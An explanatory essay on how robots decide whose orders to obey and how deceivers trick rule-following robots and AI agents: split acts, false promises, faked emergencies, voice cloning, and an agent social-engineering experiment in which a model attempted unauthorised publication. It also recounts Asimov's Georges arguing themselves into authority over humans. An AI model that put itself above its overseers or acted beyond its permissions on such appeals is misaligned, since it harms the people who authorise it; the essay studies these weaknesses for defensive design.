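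The tone of a robot's response also matters. In another experiment, 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two players the game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot responded with a mild question, such as whether the player should really be asking that, or with a rebuke that ended "It's wrong!" Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less. They found the question somewhat too gentle for the wallet request, but the robot's likeability showed no similar fall. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot that is unsure how strongly to object may do better to err on the gentle side.

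This favours Murphy and Woods's polite request for confirmation over their warning, at least when the robot can't tell an overstepping employee from an intruder. The robot still has to refuse clearly. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot that merely asks for clarification of an improper request can have a bad influence on the speaker and anyone watching.

### Stop orders

A robot following Briggs and Scheutz's two role rules has no obligation to obey a stranger who shouts "stop", because it has no record of the stranger as a superior. Factory machines, by contrast, commonly have an emergency-stop button that anyone can use, because the person who sees the danger may not be the person in charge, and checking a badge first would delay the stop until it was too late to help.

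A designer could give a robot the same property with one more rule, in which "obl_stop" is an obligation that any human can create:

want(β, stopped(α)) ∧ human(β) ⇒ obl_stop(α, β, stopped(α))

The safety rule would still apply, so the robot could refuse to freeze halfway down a staircase with a patient in its arms. But that rule counts any possible harm, so a robot could use it to refuse almost any order to stop. It is probably better to define "stopped" as reaching the nearest safe position, which on the staircase might be the next landing.

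Releasing an emergency-stop button doesn't restart the machine. Someone has to do that deliberately. If a robot likewise accepts "stop" from anyone but "carry on" only from people with authority, a stranger can delay it but can't make it do anything else.

How much time a robot loses to needless stops depends largely on how it restarts. Suppose teenagers in a shopping centre shout "stop" at a cleaning robot 40 times a day. If each shout pauses it for ten seconds, it loses less than seven minutes. If a supervisor has to come and restart it, at five minutes a time, it loses three hours and twenty minutes, and the supervisor may well turn the feature off. Restarting after a short pause would be dangerous for someone whose foot is under the robot, so it should resume only when its sensors show that nobody is in the way. A stop button on the robot's body can require a supervisor to restart it,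 since a prankster has to walk up to the robot to press the button.

Orders to wait need more care than orders to stop. Clarke quotes a passage in which an Asimov character tells a robot not to move, speak or hear anyone until he says its name again, and the robot sits completely still. A person given such an order would still notice a fire, or realise that the man was never coming back. Asimov doesn't seem to have settled whether the Laws still operate in a waiting robot. If they don't, the robot won't act when someone near it is in danger.

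An order that anyone may give should therefore stop the robot's movement and nothing else. If the prankster in the park says "stop", the caretaker robot can stand still, keep watching the sleeping woman and phone her daughter. The same limit makes Clarke's security guard somewhat harder to disable, because its camera and alarm stay on when an intruder halts it. The intruder could still hold it in place by repeating "stop" every ten seconds. After a few repetitions, the robot could ask a human operator whether to keep obeying, and stay still until it gets an answer.

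### Robots that judge fitness

The people assigned to give a robot orders may not be the ones best suited to do so. In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), Asimov asks whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot, a criminal, or a decent person who doesn't know enough to foresee the consequences. The robots in the story try to answer this by judging each person on merit.

U.S. Robots has so far supplied its robots to space stations and colonies, where most people are trained scientists and engineers. According to Writing Atlas' plot summary of *That Thou Art Mindful of Him*, the law bans the robots on Earth, the public fears them, and the company is two years from liquidation. On Earth the robots would have to obey all kinds of people. The director of research designs a series nicknamed George, meant to start by obeying everybody and gradually learn whose orders deserve to be obeyed. George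 Ten gets stuck and asks to talk to his predecessor, George Nine.

Together they suggest that the company start with robot birds and insects, which do so little that they don't need the Three Laws. People would then get used to having robots around. The company puts both Georges in storage, but their power occasionally rises enough for them to exchange a few words, and over a long time they complete an argument:

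1. A robot should obey an educated, principled and rational person in preference to an ignorant, immoral and irrational one.
2. Skin colour, disability and other features of the body have no bearing on this.
3. The Georges are among the most educated, principled and rational individuals on the planet, and differ from humans only in body.
4. The Georges' orders should therefore take priority over those of ordinary humans.

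The rule about bodies leads to the Georges' conclusion because nothing limits who may be a candidate, so the robots judging the candidates can choose themselves. In a robot that ranked only people, the same rule would be a sensible safeguard against prejudice. Under Briggs and Scheutz's administrator rule, a robot could not gain authority by being judged the best candidate. The robot receiving the order looks up whether β is its administrator, and if it has no record of this, evidence about β's education does not change the result.

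The story shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. But Asimov assumes that the Georges are as principled and rational as they judge themselves to be, and nobody else judges this. He also assumes that a robot told to rank people would feel free to reconsider who counts as a person. He arranged the plot to bring this about, so it isn't evidence that real robots would do the same, and a designer could exclude robots from the ranking with a single line.

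Even if they were excluded, the person best fit to give orders might have no right to do so. A professor of medicine who walks past the bench in the park may be better educated and more rational than the woman asleep on it, but the decisions about her care are still hers. A robot that obeyed the fittest person present would let any well-spoken stranger make those decisions, and an impostor can fake education and good character more easily than he can get his name into the robot's records.

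A robot can still treat signs that a person is unfit to give orders as a reason to hesitate. If a supervisor who can hardly stand tells a forklift robot to clear the loading bay, the robot could ask another supervisor to confirm. It would then obey only people who have the role and also seem competent, so a mistake about competence would cause a refusal or a delay but never give a stranger control. Such mistakes would most affect people who sound confused but aren't, such as an owner whose speech is slurred after a stroke. The robot should need strong evidence before it doubts someone's competence, and should never apply this test to an order to stop.

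### Duly constituted authority

Terry Pratchett's golems, clay servants in the Discworld novels, leave it to other people to decide who is fit to give orders. A golem carries out an order until somebody tells it to stop. According to the Discworld & Terry Pratchett Wiki's *Golems* entry, an owner who forgets a golem he set digging in the garden may end up with a hole right through the world. A scroll inside a golem's head carries a rule against harm, with an exception for orders from "duly constituted authority", which in *Going Postal* means Lord Vetinari, the city's ruler.

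Vetinari's authority doesn't come from his wisdom, so a wiser golem would have no claim to it. This blocks the Georges' argument. But the rule also lets the ruler order golems to do harm, which makes them as dangerous as the government. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls this variant of the First Law "highly plausible", and armies and police forces work in much the same way.

Pratchett's joke depends on a golem being able to tell which authority is duly constituted. In a coup, two people may give orders in the name of the same office, and a robot that consulted an out-of-date list would obey whichever one it listed. In *Making Money* (2007), the banker Cosmo Lavish tries to replace Vetinari by taking on his identity. He has little success with the city, but he might more easily have convinced a golem that identified the ruler by his clothes and manner.

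The same novel has a second kind of golem, some 60,000 years old, from the lost civilisation of Um. These golems obey anyone who dresses in gold, as the priests of Um did. The priests are long dead, and nobody can reach the golems' instructions to change them. When 4,000 of them arrive in the city, the hero, a former con man, puts on a golden suit and orders them to bury themselves ten miles away. Neighbouring rulers remain alarmed at the size of his army until they learn from an anonymous message how he controls it. The golems are then useless for war, because any enemy dressed in gold can countermand their orders.

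## How can a robot that follows its rules be tricked into doing harm?

The golden golems are easy to misuse because anyone can dress in gold. A robot that obeys only people with authority and refuses every order it recognises as harmful is much harder to misuse. But someone can still get it to hurt people by controlling what it believes.

### Splitting the act

In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley works out how a poisoner could use robots that all obey the Three Laws. As Clarke summarises the method, a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk, then tells another to serve it. The first robot doesn't know that the chemical is poisonous or that anyone will drink the milk. The second knows that someone will drink the milk, but not that a chemical has been added.

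Baley is so angry about this that he accuses roboticists of defrauding humanity by leaving words out of the First Law. He argues that the law really means a robot must avoid any act that "to its knowledge would injure a human being", and must never "knowingly allow a human being to come to harm". Under this qualification, the knowledge clause, a robot breaks the rule only if it knows that harm will follow.

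Deleting the clause wouldn't solve the problem. The second robot would still serve the milk because it wouldn't know about the poison, though serving it would now break the First Law.

A rule could limit risk instead of requiring certainty. Suppose each robot refuses an order if

P(harm | this action, what this robot knows) > t

where t is the highest risk it may accept, say one in 10,000. The first robot might put the risk at one in 100,000, since people stir all sorts of things into milk. The second might put it at one in a million. Both go ahead, although anyone who knew about the two orders and the chemical would put the probability close to 1. A stricter limit doesn't help. To the second robot the poisoned glass looks like every other glass, so a limit low enough to stop it from serving this one would stop it from serving milk at all.

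The harm comes from two actions combined, so a rule applied to each action separately does not prevent it. The same thing can happen with only one robot. In "Little Lost Robot", another story Clarke discusses, officials obtain robots that may not injure people but have no duty to prevent harm, so that the robots won't "rescue" staff whose work involves brief, fairly harmless exposure to radiation. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards somebody, knowing that it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight is falling, the robot's rules allow it to let the weight hit the person.

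The full First Law would make this robot catch the weight, since it can see what is about to happen. The law wouldn't save the person drinking the milk, because neither robot has the missing fact. Baley also worries about a warship with a robot brain and no crew. The ship might assume that other ships had no crews either and destroy them with everyone on board, without breaking the First Law as he rewords it.

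### A promise at the edge of a table

The sonar on the NAO robot in Briggs and Scheutz's laboratory had detected no surface ahead, and the robot had twice refused to walk off the table. Then the person said "I will catch you" and repeated the order, and the robot stepped forward.

Briggs and Scheutz had let the robot refuse any unsafe goal, meaning one that might harm any agent, itself included. In symbols, where ∃α means "there is some agent α", the definition is:

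∃α: hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)

The software also needs rules about which actions might cause harm, and the demonstration used one for the edge of a surface. If H stands for "walking forward one metre might harm me", the rule is:

ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(H) ⇒ H

If there is no support ahead and the robot has no exception on record, walking forward might harm it. Both conditions held before the promise, so the software inferred that the walk might harm the robot, classed it as unsafe and allowed the robot to refuse.

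Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how the software turns "I will catch you" into an exception. Once the software has that exception, the rule no longer produces H, and nothing else marks the walk as unsafe. The speaker is still the robot's superior, so the rules about supervisors require it to obey, even though the sonar reading hasn't changed and there is still no support ahead.

Under the rules about supervisors and administrators, the robot checks whether a person is authorized to give an order. None of the published rules has it check whether the person's promise is credible, including whether the person is standing close enough, can hold a 9.5-pound robot, and intends to keep the promise.

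The person caught the robot as promised, so nobody deceived it in this demonstration. But the robot had to step off the table before it could know whether the promise was true, and its rules would have led it to take the same step if the person had been lying. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge this in Scientific American, writing that a malicious person could have tricked "our credulous robot" into walking off the table and badly damaged it. They present the work as a promising first step.

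Removing the exception would make the robot less useful, because it could never let anyone help it down from a table. A stricter rule might be:

promised(β, catch) ∧ inPosition(β) ∧ credible(β) ⇒ exception(H)

A robot could use a downward-pointing camera to check whether the person β is in position. Checking that β is credible is much harder, and how much evidence the robot needs should depend on what could go wrong. In the demonstration, only the robot was at risk. The same kind of exception could hurt a person if, for example, a robot let go of an occupied wheelchair at the top of a ramp because somebody at the bottom had promised to catch the wheelchair.

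### Emergencies as levers

People can also move a robot by making it believe that one of its most important rules applies. In Asimov's "Runaround", the engineers Powell and Donovan do this to free Speedy, a robot who is circling the selenium because a weak order balances his strong self-protection. They start with the Third Law, which tells him to protect himself, and throw jars of oxalic acid behind him. In the heat, the acid gives off carbon monoxide, which is dangerous to him. Speedy moves away from the gas towards them, but goes back to circling when it drifts off. Powell realises that they can only shift the point where the order and the self-protection balance.

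He then tries the First Law. He rides out into the sunlight on an older robot, gets off, and walks towards Speedy until he has gone too far to return alive without him. He pleads that the sun will kill him. Speedy hesitates, quotes more Gilbert and Sullivan, and finally carries him back to the shade.

The older robot isn't supposed to move without a rider, but it also comes to rescue Powell. He orders it to stay away because he needs Speedy to come instead, but it keeps coming. Its belief that a man is in danger overrides both a built-in restriction and the man's direct order.

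In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell describes the engineers as exploiting an overriding law. Powell really was in danger, but a deceiver could get the same result by convincingly faking it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a nurse robot that ignores one patient's request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. A nurse robot should do this, but if a man fakes a heart attack, the robot may also leave a trolley full of drugs for his accomplice to take.

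This makes the highest-ranking rule the most useful one to a deceiver, because a robot that believes the rule applies will set aside all the rules below it. Some proposals for real robots have a similar weakness. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users override certain refusals in an emergency, such as a robot taxi's refusal to leave the road because the ground would damage it. A passenger who wanted to wreck the taxi could claim that a friend was bleeding to death in the back seat. Users would also have to prove that they are authorised and accept liability. These requirements would stop most strangers and make some authorised passengers hesitate, but they don't check whether the emergency is real.

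Clarke describes a harder case, in which a person orders a robot to harm someone and threatens to kill himself unless it obeys. The First Law forbids the robot to injure the victim, but also forbids it to let the speaker die through inaction. One of the later novels gives a partial answer, that harming someone by acting is generally worse than doing so by failing to act, if other things are roughly equal. The speaker can get around this by demanding a harm much less serious than his own death.

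Suppose the robot simply minimises expected harm, and counts a death as 100 and a broken arm as 5. If the speaker demands that it break somebody's arm, it will do so whenever

p × 100 > 5

where p is the probability that he will carry out the threat if it refuses. He only has to convince it that p is above 5%, and no sensor can measure his intentions. If the robot gives in once, other people learn that such threats work.

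A better rule would forbid the robot to hurt a third person in response to any threat, but still require it to treat the threat as possibly real. The robot could stay with the speaker, call for help and move anything dangerous out of reach. The speaker would then get help if he needed it, but he couldn't make the robot hurt somebody else by threatening his own life.

A false emergency can also harm the person a robot is supposed to protect. A relative who wants to keep an elderly woman at home could tell her care robot she will certainly fall if she goes out. Sorell argues that a robot should respect a competent adult's decision to take a steep walk, as long as it risks only minor injury. A robot designed this way would be harder for the relative to exploit, because a warning about a small risk wouldn't justify stopping the woman.

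### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is for the robot to ask why someone wants a thing done. The owner who told a household robot to pour olive oil while it was still in the kitchen would have noticed her mistake if the robot had asked what the oil was for. A poisoner will lie, perhaps by saying that he wants to see how the chemical affects milk and will then throw the milk away. But his lie has to fit the order, and the robot can remember it. If the robot later sees someone raise the glass to drink, it has a reason to object.

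If a hospital robot gets 500 orders a day and takes ten seconds to ask about each one, it spends about 83 minutes a day on questions. Slavkovik and colleagues recognise that examining every command would make machines less efficient, and suggest doing so only in certain circumstances, such as when an order interrupts a task or raises an ethical concern. If one order in 50 led to a question, the robot would lose less than two minutes a day. But the order to serve the milk would probably not prompt a question, since nothing about it is unusual. Questions can also intrude on privacy, for instance when a patient has to explain to a machine why she wants clean sheets.

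A robot can often check a claim with its own sensors. It could look for a pair of hands below the table, or check whether the man on the hospital floor is breathing. This works best for facts the robot can observe right then. The hands may move away before it jumps, and testing every glass of milk for every poison would take too long. A deceiver who knows the robot well can choose a lie it can't check. In Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz give the example of a disgruntled employee who understands an industrial robot's limited senses and tricks it into wreaking havoc in a factory or warehouse.

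Checking is most harmful when the emergency is real. Clarke writes of "paralysis by analysis", when a robot must choose between protecting someone immediately and collecting more data that might reveal a better plan. The robot can sometimes avoid this choice by starting with actions that do little harm if the story is false. The robot with the drugs trolley could call the cardiac team at once, lock the trolley, and then go to the man. A false alarm would waste the team's time, but the accomplice couldn't open the drawers.

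Neither questions nor sensors deal directly with a harmful act split between robots, because each robot still sees only its own part. Shared records might help. If the first robot recorded "added unidentified liquid to this glass" and the second looked up the glass before serving it, the second could refuse. The record has to be about the glass, because a list of what each robot did that morning would help only if the second robot could tell which entry concerned the milk it was holding.

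Such records would log everything the members of a household ate, drank and asked for, and an employer, an insurer or an abusive partner might want to read them. The poisoner could also avoid the log by adding the poison himself. A robot could stop him by refusing every glass with a gap in its recorded history, but it would then refuse nearly every drink a person had poured. Limiting the records to a few dangerous things, such as medicines and cleaning chemicals, would protect more privacy and still catch some divided acts.

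Links between robots also create risks. In *The Naked Sun*, a network connects Solaria's millions of robots, so a criminal could direct them from anywhere on the planet. A robot can use another robot's records without obeying its orders, but a false record would still mislead every robot that read it.

The most cautious fix is for the robot to refuse any irreversible act that depends on an unverified claim. This rule would have kept the NAO on the table, since a fall might have broken it. It would also stop a robot from demolishing a wall because a stranger said the building was empty. It wouldn't stop the second robot in the poisoning, because that robot didn't rely on any claim that the milk was safe and had no reason to suspect that it wasn't.

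Applied strictly, the rule could stop a robot from acting in a real emergency, when doing nothing may be just as irreversible. If someone shouts that a child is trapped behind a locked door, the robot can't undo breaking the door, but the child could die if it waits. The rule therefore has to let the robot compare the harm from acting on a false claim with the harm from ignoring a true one. In this case the robot should risk breaking the door needlessly, because a child's death would be far worse.

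Whether a robot should let a user override its refusal also depends on who would get hurt. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that users should be able to override a refusal that protects only themselves, as when a surgeon judges a risky approach necessary and a medical robot objects. They would not allow an override that endangers people nearby, who haven't consented to the risk. The distinction is useful, but a deceiver can exploit it by saying "I'm the only one here", so the robot has to check that claim before accepting the override.

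A robot that refuses a request can often still help. In an example from Kuzmenko and Shvai, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate heavier than the robot's rated capacity, and the robot declines but offers to bring a dolly. The NAO could similarly have asked the person to lift it down. Such an offer gives an honest person nearly everything they wanted without helping someone who wanted the robot to fall.

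### Who is responsible?

For centuries, people have used other people the way Baley's poisoner uses robots. In *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, an English case from 1573, a man who wanted to kill his wife gave her a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their daughter, who died. The court held him guilty of the daughter's murder, though he hadn't meant her to eat the apple, and held his wife innocent because she didn't know about the poison.

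Under a principle of modern law called innocent agency, a court can convict someone who commits an offence by using another person as an instrument. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency* illustrates it with the 19th-century English case of Michael. A mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. Under the principle, the boy's act counts as the mother's.

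Like the boy, a deceived robot carries out the harmful act without understanding it. Clarke quotes a similar argument from a story in which a man pretended to attack a defective robot and it broke his arm while defending itself. On this argument, nobody could morally blame the robot, because it couldn't know that the bone would break. The knowledge clause works well as a rule about blame but poorly as a safety rule, because a robot can hurt someone without knowing it.

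If the nurse had known about the poison and given it anyway, a court could have convicted her, but a robot couldn't be liable even if its memory contained every detail of the plan. This is because AI has no legal status, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025). The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law, has warned of "liability gaps" in which an AI system causes harm and nobody is liable. In a discussion paper, it mentions, but does not propose, the "potentially radical option" of giving AI systems some form of legal personality. Legal personality would do little for the victims of a deceived robot unless the robot also had money or insurance to pay them.

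When someone deliberately tricks a robot into hurting a person, most of the blame clearly belongs to the deceiver. The robot's ability to follow complicated instructions doesn't excuse them, just as they wouldn't be excused for using a five-year-old. Blame is harder to assign to pranksters, because they may intend only a joke. The prankster who sent the caretaker robot for pizza didn't mean to harm the sleeping woman, but he could have seen that the robot was looking after her.

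The operator, the person or organisation that runs the robot, is responsible for where it works and who can reach it. If a hospital knows its robot accepts spoken promises but still lets it push wheelchairs past a staircase open to the public, the hospital shares the blame when a visitor tricks the robot. A hospital also shares the blame if it ignored an earlier, similar incident.

Slavkovik and colleagues would transfer some liability to a user who overrides a refusal. When the override breaks a norm, such as a traffic law, they require the user to both understand this and accept liability. The requirement to understand matters if someone has deceived the user too. A nurse who overrides a robot's refusal because of a forged message from a doctor may have pressed "I accept liability", but she didn't understand what she was accepting.

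A designer can be at fault for making a robot easy to trick, even without having met the deceiver. The knowledge clause does not excuse designers, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen, even if they never thought of it themselves. Briggs and Scheutz wrote in Scientific American in 2017 that humans must take responsibility for these machines and that some people "will inevitably attempt to deceive" them, so designers since then could hardly argue that a false promise was unforeseeable.

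Nobody can guard against every foreseeable trick, so cost matters too. American courts sometimes ask whether

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a downward-facing camera adds $20 to the price of a robot. Without it, there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody will trick the robot into a fall that causes $50,000 of injuries. The expected loss is $50, so leaving out the camera would be negligent. If the only effective precaution cost $5,000, leaving it out might be reasonable, though selling the robot for use near staircases might not be.

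A robot's designer or operator can still be at fault when someone else tricks the robot into doing harm. A court can convict the person who lied and also make the manufacturer compensate the victim, who may have no other way to get any money.

All this assumes that investigators can find out what happened. Briggs and Scheutz point out that the disgruntled employee could make it look as though the robot had malfunctioned, and the designer might then be blamed for the employee's lie. The lie is harder to hide if the robot records what people tell it as well as what it does. But an entry such as "supervisor said the floor was clear" identifies the liar only if the speaker really was the supervisor.

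## How can a robot tell that people are who they say they are?

A robot must know who is speaking before its log can be used to identify a liar or its rules about supervisors can keep strangers out. It can check a physical trait such as a face or voice, something the person carries, or a secret they know. It can also confirm an order through a second channel, such as a message to the owner's phone.

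Most of these methods depend on enrolment, when the robot first stores a face, a badge or a PIN under somebody's name. If a lodger enrols his own face under the owner's name, even a perfect face recogniser will identify him as the owner. Enrolment should therefore be one of the orders that only an administrator may give.

### The evidence and how it fails

To recognise a face, software turns the camera image into a list of numbers and compares it with the list it stored at enrolment. It accepts the person if

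similarity(new sample, stored sample) ≥ threshold

Face recognition suits a robot whose users have their hands full, since they only have to look at it. But the right person may match less closely in poor light or a surgical mask, and the wrong person may match more closely if they are an identical twin or hold up a good photograph. A liveness check tests whether the sample comes from a living person in front of the sensor. The robot might ask the person to turn their head, or use a depth camera to see whether the face is flat. These checks can fail too. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of security research on humanoid robots, cites attacks that exposed weaknesses in depth-based authentication.

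Voice recognition compares samples in much the same way, and it works in the dark or from the next room. A cold or a noisy kitchen can make the robot reject its owner, and a recording can make it accept someone else. Asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase defeats a recording but not voice-cloning software, which learns to imitate a person from a sample of their speech and can then say anything in that voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. They didn't test voice-recognition software, but their findings are relevant to any robot that passes doubtful cases to a human operator, who has to judge the voice by ear.

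Unlike a bank's telephone line, a robot can look for the person whose voice it hears. If an order seems to come from a loudspeaker or an empty corner, the robot can ask the speaker to come into view. Surve and colleagues describe commands that got past voice authentication although humans could not hear them, so people nearby would not notice such an attack.

A robot can verify a badge, key fob or phone by radio, and an administrator can cancel a lost one, which isn't possible with a face. But people lend badges, lose them and leave them on desks. A badge also doesn't show who is talking. If a nurse wearing a badge stands beside a visitor, the robot may attribute the visitor's order to the nurse.

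Spoken passwords are a poor way for a robot to identify people, because anyone within earshot can learn them. Typing a PIN is safer, but it's awkward for someone carrying a tray and may be impossible for someone with dementia.

A second channel can provide evidence that the speaker might not control. When a voice orders the robot to unlock the medicine cabinet, the robot can message the daughter's phone to ask whether she gave the order. It has to use the number in its own records, since an impostor could give it a different one. The method fails if the impostor has her phone, the phone has no signal, or she is used to pressing "yes" without reading.

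NIST's digital identity guidelines for online services, revised in 2025, allow a face or fingerprint only in combination with a physical device. People show their faces to everybody they meet, so a face can't serve as a secret. Robots have been slower to get such protections. Surve and colleagues reviewed 89 studies and found that the interface between humans and robots was the least developed area of humanoid security. Researchers had documented attacks on it well but had tested few practical defences. Several attacks on sensors, by contrast, already had concrete countermeasures.

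### Counting the errors

Engineers describe an identity check by two error rates:

false rejection rate = real users' orders refused / real users' orders

false acceptance rate = impostors' orders accepted / impostors' orders

Take a household robot that recognises people by voice and receives 1,000 orders a year, 990 from the household and 10 from impostors. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its false rejection rate is 5% and its false acceptance rate is 1%. Then some of the impostors get hold of cloning software, and the robot accepts 60% of cloned voices. If all ten impostor orders use a clone, the results change as follows:

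| | Impostors using their own voices | Impostors using a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Household orders refused | 49.5 of 990 | 49.5 of 990 |
| Impostor orders accepted | 0.1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Share of all refusals that stop an impostor | 17% | 7% |

Before cloning, the robot wrongly refuses a household member about once a week and obeys an impostor about once in ten years. With cloning, it obeys an impostor every two months. The household would notice no difference, because the robot still refuses them just as often.

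The false acceptance rate therefore means little without knowing what the impostors in the test did. A manufacturer who tests a recogniser on strangers speaking in their own voices may honestly report 1%, but that figure doesn't show how often the recogniser would accept a cloned voice. A buyer should ask for a separate rate for each kind of attack.

Raising the threshold is a poor remedy here, because a good clone may resemble the owner's stored sample more closely than the owner does with a cold. Adding a second check works better. Suppose the robot also asks for approval on a phone, that real users fail this step 2% of the time, and that impostors get through it 5% of the time. If the two checks fail independently and the robot requires both, then

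false rejection = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%, or about 68 household orders a year

false acceptance = 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%, or about one impostor order every three years

Many products instead use the phone as a fallback when the voice check fails. This cuts false rejections to about one a year (0.05 × 0.02 × 990), but it lets in 62% of impostors, slightly more than the voice check alone, because an impostor only has to pass one of the two checks.

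The assumption that the checks are independent can also fail. A grandson with the owner's unlocked phone can use it to approve orders, and it probably holds hours of her voice in old messages. To spare the household trouble, the robot could require the phone check only for risky orders.

### Differences between groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between people. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that in one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers had a much smaller gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training images matter. A false match means the robot mistakes one person for another, so people in the affected groups would be easier for others to impersonate, particularly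 relatives or neighbours from the same group.

The best-known measurements of speech systems cover how well they understand words, not how well they recognise speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so these figures shouldn't be applied to a robot on sale today, but they show that a product can work tolerably for one group and badly for another. A robot that mishears a name or a passphrase may refuse a person whose voice it would have recognised.

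In the invented household, suppose the grandmother has an accent that was rare in the training data. She gives a fifth of the orders, and the robot refuses 13% of hers and 3% of everyone else's. The overall false rejection rate is still 5%:

0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%

But she receives 26 of the roughly 50 wrongful refusals. If the family gets tired of this and lowers the threshold for everyone, impostors will also be accepted more often. Recording more of her speech at enrolment or giving her a key fob would be better. Any system that uses faces or voices to keep a record of each person's reliability will make the same errors, and so will record some people's conduct under somebody else's name.

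### A genuine identity proves only identity

The daughter doesn't gain authority over her mother's medication just because the robot recognises her correctly. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested whether AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) distinguish between identity, evidence and permission.

Boots gives the example of an organisation that asks its agent to draft an event brief. Another service offers to check the facts, and the agent accepts. The service then calls itself the verification coordinator, says the brief has been checked and asks the agent to publish it at once. The service may be who it claims to be, but the organisation authorised only a draft.

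In the experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, played the agent in 1,260 episodes of two fictional briefing tasks. In one comparison, the agent had agreed to help check a brief, and the other service later asked it to release the brief externally. Half the messages also appealed to the earlier agreement, with wording such as "you should follow through". The agent tried to take the unauthorised step in 43.3% of cases without the appeal and 96.7% with it, although its permissions were the same and it still judged the evidence correctly.

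Larger models might resist this better, and software agents aren't robots. Still, the deceiver here didn't need a false identity, so a better identity check would have made no difference. Boots counted the agent's attempts separately from completed actions because a permission check outside the model can block an action the model attempts. For a robot, a cabinet lock that checks its own list of authorised people would do the same job, and it would stay shut however often the daughter said "you agreed to help with Mum's tablets".

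### Driverless cars and people who direct traffic

Household robots can enrol the people they serve, but a driverless car has to respond to officials it has never encountered. Its software checks for flashing lights, uniforms, reflective vests, cones and temporary signs, and microphones can pick up a siren. To interpret a hand signal, the software typically estimates the positions of a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists, tracks them for a second or two, and matches the movement to a gesture such as "stop" or "come on". It must also work out whom the gesture is for, since an officer waving cross traffic through wants everyone else to wait.

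A reflective vest doesn't prove that its wearer is a road worker, because vests are cheap. Most people who wear one beside a road really are road workers, so a vest is usually good evidence, but it is poor evidence when someone puts one on to misdirect a car. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what should happen if someone who isn't a police officer is directing traffic and waves the car through a red light.

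Ignoring everyone without a convincing uniform would be dangerous, because the first person to direct traffic after a crash is often a passer-by. As with spoken orders, the car should usually stop for anyone. Before obeying someone who waves it through a red light, though, it should confirm with its own sensors that the junction is clear. It should also check whether other drivers are obeying the same person, since an impostor would find it harder to recruit other drivers than to get a vest. Stopping can put a passenger at risk, because a robber could wear a vest to halt the car. If the car stops for someone it can't verify, it can connect the passenger to a remote operator, who can look through the car's cameras and help it leave.

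A driverless car also has to remember an instruction when it can no longer see the person who gave it, as a human driver does when a bus passes between them and a traffic officer. In November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its cars to improve their response to people directing traffic at intersections. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

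At an ordinary junction, a driver can go when the cross traffic clears, but that isn't enough when an officer is in charge. In May 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, entered after the cross traffic cleared, and was in an 8 mph collision with a passenger car. This account is from Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

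### California's freeway restriction

Events in November 2026 showed that driverless cars can also disregard genuine officials. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 with a traffic break while it cleared debris. In a traffic break, Hogan explains, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass.

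In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how one Waymo tried to pass patrol cars, edging towards an opening beside them and hesitating. The officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the line of stopped traffic. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways from 11 November, calling their driving there an "imminent hazard". It did so mainly because the cars kept entering construction zones, but the traffic break also contributed, a DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere else too, but its cars kept driving on city streets. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

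Rivers reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in these incidents. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

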